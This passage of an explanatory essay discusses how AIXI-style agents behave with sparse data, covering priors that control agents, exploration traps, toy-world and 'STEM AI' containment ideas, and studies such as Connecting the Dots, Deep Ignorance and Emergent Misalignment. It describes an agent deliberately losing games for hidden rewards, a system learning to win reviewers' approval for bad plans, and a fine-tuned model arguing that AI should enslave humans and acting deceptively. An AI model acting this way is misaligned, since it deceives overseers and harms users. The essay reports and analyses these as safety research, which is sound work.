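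Knowing about the larger world might not be enough either. Many other improbable worlds also fit the record, and some of them favour the opposite move. The tie goes to whichever side has the greater weighted stakes, which can depend on the reference machine. (If the stakes balance exactly, the theory allows either move.)

The limit of a millionth also depends on the 40-bit lead and on the number of steps left:

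| Lead of the game world | Steps left | Most that AIXI would give up in the game world |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 bits | 2^20 | 0.000001 |
| 40 bits | 2^40 | 1 |
| 20 bits | 2^20 | 1 |
| 2 bits | 2^20 | about 260,000 |

After a short record, leads of only a few bits are common. With a lead of 2 bits, AIXI might lose thousands of games on purpose if doing so could earn a large enough reward in the larger world, and the observer's prediction would be useless. The limit also requires bounded rewards. If rewards in the larger world could be arbitrarily large, no lead would be big enough to rule out deliberate losing, and Leike notes that with unbounded rewards even defining the best action is no longer straightforward.

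### Beliefs that AIXI never tests

A sequence predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. It can therefore hold a false belief about an action forever if it never takes that action.

Suppose AIXI has 1,000 steps left and two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 each time. The first pull of the right lever fixes all the rewards from then on, and AIXI has two hypotheses about it. One, with probability 0.4, is that the reward will be 1 per step, and the other, with probability 0.6, is that it will be 0. The expected total reward is 500 for pulling left every time and 400 for pulling right, so AIXI pulls left. Both hypotheses predicted the 0.5 it receives, so their weights don't change. The same comparison holds at every later step, with smaller totals, so AIXI never pulls right. If the right lever would have given 1 per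 step, AIXI gets half the reward it could have had, even though it predicts every input correctly.

AIXI explores when it expects exploring to increase its total reward. If the agent could go back to the left lever after a disappointing pull, it would lose at most 0.5 by trying the right one and might gain about 500. The plan "try right once, then use the better lever" has an expected value of about 700, so AIXI would try the right lever immediately. In the other case, it doesn't try the right lever because it believes a mistake would be permanent.

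Leike proves that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges on the truth, but the theorem doesn't extend to policies that AIXI isn't following. Laurent Orseau showed that this gap can do permanent harm, which he calls the "good enough effect". Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 and an exploratory action that leads down a long corridor with almost no reward. If AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often, it would learn to expect almost nothing each time. But it can't expect so little, because this environment is the true one, so it keeps at least its original weight, and the safe action is always available there. So AIXI must stop exploring at some point. Another environment could be identical up to that point and then give high rewards for exploring. AIXI would behave the same way there and never discover those rewards.

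It makes sense for an agent to leave a lever alone if it has good reason to believe the lever is dangerous. But an agent with few data has hardly any evidence about which actions are dangerous, so its caution comes mostly from its prior.

### Reference machines that control the agent

Changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of bits to the total prediction loss. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs universal priors that make AIXI behave very badly, which proves that no similar limit applies to its actions.

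One of these, the "indifference prior", makes every action equally good. When AIXI has two possible actions and cares only about its first m steps, the reference machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask, with one bit for each step, and runs the rest of the program normally. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine sends the environment the opposite action to the one AIXI chose. All masks have the same length, so every hypothesis in which one action is rewarded at a given step has an equally probable copy in which the other action is rewarded. The agent can't learn which action is better, because the mask's bits for past steps give no information about the next bit. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's formula permits any behaviour.

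This machine is very contrived. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, so if m is a million, every hypothesis starts with a million bits of mask. The proof also needs a new machine if the agent's lifetime gets longer. Leike and Hutter say that people should consider the machine unnatural.

Their "dogmatic prior" is more worrying. Choose any computable policy π, however foolish, and a small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent obeys π. After the first disobedient action, ν pays nothing for ever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". Then mix the two:

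$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, because it contains everything that ξ contains. While the agent obeys, ν and ξ give every input the same probability, so the weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and the weight of ξ at ε/(1 + ε).

The rest of the proof compares the value of disobeying with the value of obeying, with rewards scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. Disobeying is worth nothing if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) on average. Obeying is worth the same under both, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, AIXI is 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell, and nothing that happens while it obeys can change that figure. It will abandon π only if it expects π to earn 1 per cent or less of the maximum.

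Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI will follow it and do worse than random guessing. An agent that cared only about its next reward would disobey π as soon as it was confident that π's guess would be wrong. But an agent that looks further ahead expects to average a third of a point per bit by following π, which is far above ε, so it doesn't risk disobeying.

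The dogmatic machine needs only $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. In prediction, a 7-bit difference would soon stop mattering, as it did for the agent using machine B, because the next bit arrives regardless of what the agent believes. But the dogmatic agent's false belief is about what would happen if it disobeyed, and because it never disobeys, it never gets evidence against that belief.

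A dogmatic prior could concern someone who wants AIXI to be useful and interest someone who wants to control it, but the theorem shows only that such priors exist. An ordinary machine has a short program that punishes the first departure from "always press 0", and it should have another of about the same length that rewards that departure. The expected punishment and reward may roughly cancel, although nobody has shown that they do. Requiring the chosen machine and a reference machine to have short interpreters for each other would exclude extreme cases, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

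Leike adds a third example, which paralyses AIXItl, the cut-down version of AIXI. AIXItl runs only programs that it can prove don't exaggerate the reward they will earn. Leike's machine works normally but also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, and would print an impossibly high value if it found one. It never will if arithmetic is consistent, but arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any program and never acts.

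### What is left of AIXI's optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI maximises this quantity, so it gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

A different machine can reverse the ranking. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary test. They also keep AIXI fixed and change the test, putting nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell, where the reward is always 0, and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. AIXI then scores almost 0, and any policy that starts with a different action scores almost 1. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal prior makes it almost the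 most intelligent policy. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also objects to the measure, but because it rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy. Any two different policies choose different actions after some record. Some computable environment leads to that record, then gives a reward of 1 forever after one of the actions and 0 forever after the other. Either action can be the rewarded one, so each policy does better than the other in some environment, and neither does at least as well as the other in all of them.

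AIXI still maximises expected reward under its own prior. Leike and Hutter accept that it may serve as a gold standard for AI, but conclude that it is a relative theory because it depends on the choice of machine. That seems right, and the dependence is hardest to avoid when data are scarce.

### Agents that explore more

The most direct remedy is to make the agent explore when AIXI wouldn't. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected reward eventually approaches the best possible in every environment it might be in. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal because of the good enough effect, but several related agents satisfy some version of the definition.

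Knowledge-seeking agents ignore rewards and try to learn. Orseau's early version looked for inputs it had considered improbable, so noise could distract it, because static is always surprising. A later version maximises the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. This agent learns even the value of policies it isn't following, and it would test the larger world in the chess example if it could. But the test would yield only about $4\times10^{-11}$ bits on average, so the agent would try to learn almost everything else first.

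Tor Lattimore's BayesExp combines this agent with AIXI. It calculates how much it could expect to learn by exploring. If this is above a threshold, it explores for long enough to see most of the consequences it plans for. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold falls over time, so BayesExp eventually explores even when it expects to learn only a little. Its average shortfall goes to zero for any reference machine, as long as the period it plans for grows more slowly than its age.

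Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the posterior weights, acts for a while as though that environment were the real one, and then draws again. Leike proves that its expected shortfall also goes to zero. With the two levers, it would draw the favourable hypothesis 40 per cent of the time and pull the right lever. If it drew the other hypothesis, it would pull the left lever, learn nothing, and draw again later with the same odds. Given enough time, it would certainly pull the right lever, even though it believed there was a 60 per cent chance that this would end all future rewards.

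The extra exploration can also lose a lot of reward when there are no traps. In one of Leike's examples, a known lever gives a reward slightly below 1, one of n others gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 others, the known lever gives 0.999, and the agent has 1,000 steps. AIXI pulls the known lever every time and loses 1 point in total compared with an agent that knew the best lever from the start. Thompson sampling tries the others one by one and loses about 500.

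An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore traps in case they contain something valuable. Once it is caught in one, every action is equally bad, so any action is optimal. Leike quotes Toby Ord's summary: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." BayesExp, for example, may have to take actions that it calculates are very likely to be disastrous. AIXI's reluctance to explore looks more reasonable in comparison, at least if the actions it avoids really are dangerous.

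Leike shows that Thompson sampling's total loss grows more slowly than time in environments that always allow recovery from mistakes, given some conditions on how the agent discounts later rewards. No agent can guarantee this in every environment. If one of two buttons leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the agent must press one before it has seen anything, each choice leads to hell in one of the two possible worlds.

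These guarantees concern the limit of infinitely many steps, so an agent could waste any finite number of steps and still satisfy them. They therefore don't determine what an agent should do after 20 bits. When the record is short, they offer a way to collect more evidence, but they don't establish whether collecting it is worth the danger.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

AIXI's mixture also contains programs that print inputs for a while and then nothing more. Nobody can filter them all out in advance, so AIXI's probabilities for its next input can add up to less than one. Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying.

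Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the missing probability could equally well represent complete ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that it matches a real chance of death. If it represents ignorance, the agent needs a way to value a future it has no opinion about. One option is to assume the worst, using a Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to one.

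One of their examples shows how much the interpretation can matter. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the environment stops without giving the reward. A reward at step t is multiplied by $2^{-t}$, so always taking action 1 has a total value of 1.

| What the missing probability means | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
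|---|---:|---:|
| Death, with no further rewards | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |

Assuming the worst makes the agent bolder here because the lowest reward in this environment is 1. In the worst future it considers, it receives 1 at every step, which is better than death. If all rewards were negative, assuming the worst would make the agent less bold. An agent that equated silence with death might seek silence, since death would end its losses, while an agent that assumed the worst would expect the largest loss at every later step.

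When the lowest possible reward is zero, the two interpretations give the same values. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the standard value formula is then a worst-case calculation. So AIXI with ordinary rewards behaves like a pessimist wherever its hypotheses stop making predictions.

They also let the agent maximise functions of its record other than total reward, as long as the functions are continuous, which roughly means that the distant future can't matter too much. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose a button works only once and gives a reward of 1 − 1/t if the agent presses it at step t. Pressing it one step later always gives a larger reward, but never pressing it gives none.

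Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and say that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. An agent could instead ignore the hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and rescale the rest, as Solomonoff did. The choice should matter most when the agent has little data. If the real environment never stops, the missing probability shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but after a few bits it can still be large enough to change what the agent does.

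## Can a system with narrow knowledge be predicted or constrained?

Someone who builds a very capable system can choose to show it very little. A system that has seen only chess games or number sequences might never find out that people exist, and some researchers have hoped that this would make it safer and easier to predict. Their hope involves three separate questions:

1. What can the system learn about the world outside its data?
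2. Can an observer who knows the data work out what the system believes?
3. Do its data and beliefs determine what it will do?

A system with narrow knowledge can still be hard to predict. After observing ten zeros, AIXI has learned almost nothing about the outside world, but an observer who doesn't know its reference machine can't tell whether it expects another zero or a one. Even an observer who knew AIXI's leading hypothesis about a chess game might be unable to say which of two equally quick checkmates it would choose.

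Restricting the data also doesn't make an agent neutral about everything else. After a thousand chess games, its odds that planets exist are still the ones its prior implied, except for any change due to small hints in the games.

### A system that sees only mathematics

The strictest proposal is to give the system only abstract mathematics. *Deriving Our World From Small Datasets* imagines "math oracles", superintelligent systems that receive data about purely theoretical problems and return answers. They would know nothing about people, stars or their own existence, since none of these follows from a list of integers. But the post also suggests that a list of primes might give an oracle insights into the physical world. An oracle that found the pattern in the primes would understand number theory better than any human does, and primes also turn up in nature. Some cicadas, for example, spend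 a prime number of years underground before they emerge.

A commenter replied that primes work just as well on planets without cicadas, and Bayes' rule supports this. A fact that is true in every possible world, such as 17 being prime, has probability one whether or not cicadas exist, so learning it can't change the probability that they do. If the oracle starts by assigning a 10 per cent probability to cicadas existing, it will still assign 10 per cent after seeing a million primes.

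The primes can support a conditional claim, though. Suppose a predator becomes common every 4 years. Cicadas that emerge every 16 years could meet it at its peak every time, while cicadas that emerge every 17 years would do so only once in 68 years. Some biologists explain cicadas' prime cycles this way. An oracle that understood division could work out that prime cycles would protect such insects, if there were any. This makes it more likely that cicadas have prime cycles if they exist, but not that they exist. An oracle that had seen only integers would also have no particular reason to think of insects.

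The choice of data, however, is evidence about the world it came from, because it differs between worlds. Worlds with mathematicians are more likely to produce a list of primes than worlds of dust are. Where the list stops is also evidence. Suppose it ends after exactly 1,000,000 primes. People who count in tens might choose that number one time in ten, while beings who count in twelves might choose it one time in a million. The odds would then shift by a factor of 100,000 toward people who count in tens, which is about 17 bits of evidence.

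AIXI would hardly benefit from those 17 bits. A million primes at 24 bits each fill 24 million bits, but a program of perhaps 300 bits can print them all. With the earlier figures of 16,000 bits for physics and 50,000 for the read-out rule, any one world with people in it has a weight of at most about $2^{-65{,}700}$. The evidence about counting in tens would only change the odds among such worlds. It would matter much more to a system that already had good reason to think somebody had prepared its data.

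A related idea is to let the system act, but only in a toy world. Its designers would start it in a small simulated universe, such as the Game of Life, and define its goal entirely in terms of that universe. Unlike AIXI's prior, the system's prior would assign zero probability to anything existing outside that universe, and no evidence could raise that probability. People could then look at what the system had made there and copy anything useful.

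Because the system is certain of the rules, it gives zero probability to any cell change they forbid. If it ever observed such a change, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the theory wouldn't determine what the system believed next. Critics of the idea also argue that the system might find it convenient to calculate with something that resembles the outside world, even though its prior rules one out, just as physicists calculate with many quantities that nobody observes directly.

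Some defenders of toy worlds rely on the system's goal rather than its ignorance. If the system's goal concerns only an abstract mathematical structure, it would have no reason to influence the people who watch the simulation, because doing so wouldn't advance that goal. This argument would work even if the system knew a great deal about people, provided that its goal was what the designers intended. It doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI's reward is one of its inputs, so anything that can affect that input can matter to it.

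### Leaving people out of the data

A looser restriction would allow science and engineering as well as mathematics. Hubinger (2020) calls this "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract technical problems. They would use transparency tools, which show what a network computes, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. The model could become extremely good at these problems without a detailed picture of human behaviour, so it would be much less able to trick people.

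Hubinger doesn't think this condition is sufficient. A model that considers only its technical problems could still create other models while solving them, and those models could consider things outside those problems. He also thinks the best possible STEM AI would probably have aims that conflict with people's, because many different goals give a system similar reasons to do things that people wouldn't want. But he hopes that a model without knowledge of people would be less likely to develop such aims in practice.

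*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, gives the fullest case for leaving people out of what a system knows. Its example is a very capable system that designs public transport for a new city. The designers test the system on imaginary cities, and its plans look sensible and come with good arguments. If the system knows nothing about how people judge plans, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it has an accurate model of the judges, it may have produced a plan that suits them rather than the city.

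Suppose half of a system's transport plans are good, and the reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good plans and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then 90 per cent of the approved plans are good. Now suppose the system learns what impresses the reviewers, and they approve 80 per cent of its bad plans and still 90 per cent of its good ones. Then only 53 per cent of the approved plans are good, although the system is just as good at transport as before.

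Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits. They also argue that programming errors are less dangerous in a system that knows little about people, since its mistakes are less likely to depend on what people value or fear. They admit that leaving people out of the system's models doesn't remove the problem. If engineers keep rejecting systems whose output looks wrong, they are selecting for output that looks right, whether it is or not. But Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that constantly models its judges.

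The hardest requirement of the mathematics-only proposal is complete ignorance, which this argument doesn't need. Even if the system knows that its judges exist, anything it doesn't know about them makes their approval slightly better evidence.

Leaving out knowledge of people also makes a system less useful. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that nobody knows how to specify a complicated task correctly without some model of what people want. Hubinger thinks a STEM AI could still be very valuable, for example by helping to cure major illnesses. But it couldn't help make later AI systems safe, since that work involves thinking about people. Its inventions might also make dangerous systems easier to build.

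### Traces of people in technical data

Technical data usually contain some information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. Collections of protein structures are another example. They include a disproportionate number of proteins from humans and from microbes that make humans ill, because laboratories study those most.

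How much a system could learn from such traces depends on what else it knows. *Deriving Our World From Small Datasets* suggests that the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to move, might be a tiny data set containing all of humanity's hopes and fears. The index does depend on people, but AIXI would probably model it only as a fluctuating number. Suppose it has 9,000 daily values, and a simple rule such as "close to yesterday's value" leaves about 9 bits to specify for each, or 81,000 bits in total. In the earlier example with pictures, the hypothesis of a whole universe started 64,000 bits behind a simple statistical one. With the same handicap here, it would have to save nearly 80 per cent of the 81,000 bits to catch up, which would mean foreseeing most of the news that moves the market.

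How a system is built can also be evidence about its world. AIXI's record includes its rewards, so if it gets more reward for short proofs than for long ones, it learns that its environment favours short proofs. An embedded agent, unlike AIXI, could also consider what sort of world would produce a machine built to look for short proofs.

### Limits on any predictor

Some writers argue that data would limit even an extremely intelligent system. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, answers the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned that a machine might improve itself faster and faster until nobody could stop it. In Bostrom's model, intelligence I grows at a rate equal to the effort O that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty R of improving it further:

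$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}$$

If the effort grows in proportion to intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty also grows in proportion, intelligence grows only linearly. Benthall thinks prediction is essential to intelligence, so he asks how a system that uses Bayes' rule could get better at it.

| What could improve | What limits the improvement |
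|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | Nothing is more accurate than a perfect use of Bayes' rule |
| Speed | The hardware |
| Prior | A system can't improve its prior by reasoning alone |
| Data | No fixed limit, but the system must get them from its surroundings |

He concludes that people should worry less about self-improving programs and more about who can collect and store data, though he calls his case "not a decisive argument".

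The argument fits AIXI better than it fits the machines Benthall had in mind. AIXI already calculates perfectly and its prior never changes, so only new data can improve its predictions. Real systems are far from those limits. In an online discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper*, one reader objected that a limit on self-improvement doesn't matter much if it lies far above human ability. Another pointed out that reasoning well with little memory and few data requires good approximations, which a system can learn, but agreed that strict limits on data would probably slow an intelligence explosion.

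Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base their argument on chaos, which makes small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than historical averages. If an error doubles every day, measuring the weather a thousand times more accurately extends useful forecasts by only about ten days. Each extra day requires one more bit of precision in every relevant measurement, and greater intelligence cannot supply that precision if the instruments did not record it.

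Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They say this is still uncertain, since neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances and not in others. They note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its details aren't. For example, an advertiser can profit from knowing that 3 per cent of customers will respond, even if it doesn't know which ones. Chaos limits what a system could forecast about people, but it wouldn't stop the system from discovering that people exist.

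### What an observer can foresee

To know what a system believes, an observer needs to know both its data and its prior. The data alone support a few safe predictions. If the observer can prove that the data don't depend on the answer to some question, then the data haven't changed the system's odds on that question. Proving this is easy when the data are prime numbers. It is much harder when they come from the real world, because a more capable system may find connections that the observer missed. For example, blunders late in chess games suggest that the players get tired.

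The size of the data offers a weaker guarantee. Just 33 bits are enough to single out one person from eight billion, so a record would have to be very short for its size alone to rule out a surprising conclusion.

The prior is a bigger obstacle. An observer who knows AIXI's reference machine knows its prior exactly, but no computer can work out everything that follows from it. Nobody can even write down a trained network's prior, because it depends on the network's design, random starting weights and training method, and no known formula turns these into probabilities for hypotheses. The network that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly, for instance, gave nonsensical formulas for the force.

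An observer can run an exact copy of a program on the same inputs and watch what it does, which nobody can do with the weather. This shows how the program responds to the inputs tried, but may not show how it would respond to others.

### Knowledge that developers left out

Experiments with language models show what can happen when developers withhold information. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model could work out a fact that its training data never stated. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which means that they continued the training of these existing models with new examples. (Much more capable models have since replaced both.)

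In one task, Treutlein and colleagues replaced the names of cities such as Paris with labels like "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each. The examples gave only the distances and directions between the hidden city and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some noise added to the distances. The researchers then asked the model what each hidden city was, without showing it the distances again. It named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. When they asked about local food and offered dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, it gave the right answer a probability of 57 per cent.

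| Task | What the examples contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of biased coins | The models' answers revealed whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8 in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and 8 of 8 for GPT-4 |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs | GPT-3.5 could write definitions of most of the simple functions |
| Hidden bits | Whether sums of the bits were odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values a probability of 80 per cent on average |
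| Two unnamed functions | Inputs and outputs from either function | GPT-3.5 beat the baseline but did poorly |

The coin task required models to combine evidence from many flips, since telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that both attempted, which suggests that the ability improves with scale, although the models may also have differed in other ways. Treutlein and colleagues still called the ability unreliable and thought that models at the time were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake.

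A learner given only the distances between cities could work out that the cities lie on a sphere and draw a map of them, but it couldn't discover what people eat in Paris, because the distances contain no information about food. GPT-3.5 already knew what people eat there from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to a place the model knew about. AIXI has no pretraining, so in its terms the pretraining text is part of GPT-3.5's record, and that record is neither small nor narrow.

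In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead withheld knowledge from the start of training. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 550 billion tokens of text. For some, they first removed documents related to hazardous biology. Their stronger filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is a proxy for dangerous knowledge but is not itself dangerous.

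The filtered models did much worse on those questions and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything unrelated. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data, so the result doesn't show that the filtered models would resist much longer training.

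The results of the two experiments are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Treutlein and colleagues gave their models thousands of examples that all pointed to one simple fact, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed a large body of specialised knowledge. Any hints left in the other documents weren't enough for a model of that size to reconstruct it. A larger model might infer more from the same documents.

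O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use the missing information when a question included it. The filter had removed knowledge without changing the models' ability to reason about new facts. A forecast of such a model's beliefs may therefore be out of date as soon as the model receives its next input.

### Narrow training and broad changes in behaviour

Even a good forecast of what a model has learned may not predict how it will behave. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Although the training concerned only code, the model also changed its behaviour on unrelated subjects, arguing that AI should enslave humans, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively.

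One interpretation is that the examples fit both a narrow description, "writes insecure code", and a broader one, "means to do harm". Both predict the training data equally well but differ on everything else, so the data can't determine which of them the model will follow when somebody asks for advice about a marriage. With AIXI, that would depend on the prior. With GPT-4o, it presumably depends on what pretraining made easy to learn, and the pretraining text must have included many harmful characters as well as a lot of bad code. However, a network could change its behaviour in this way without having anything like a belief about its own character.

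A system trained only on chess could hardly go wrong in the same way, because it wouldn't have learned about harmful characters or the people they might harm. But many different rules would fit its training games and still give different moves in positions outside them. If all those games came from strong players, for example, they might not determine how the system responds to an absurd move, and knowing that it has learned nothing about people wouldn't help anyone predict its reply.
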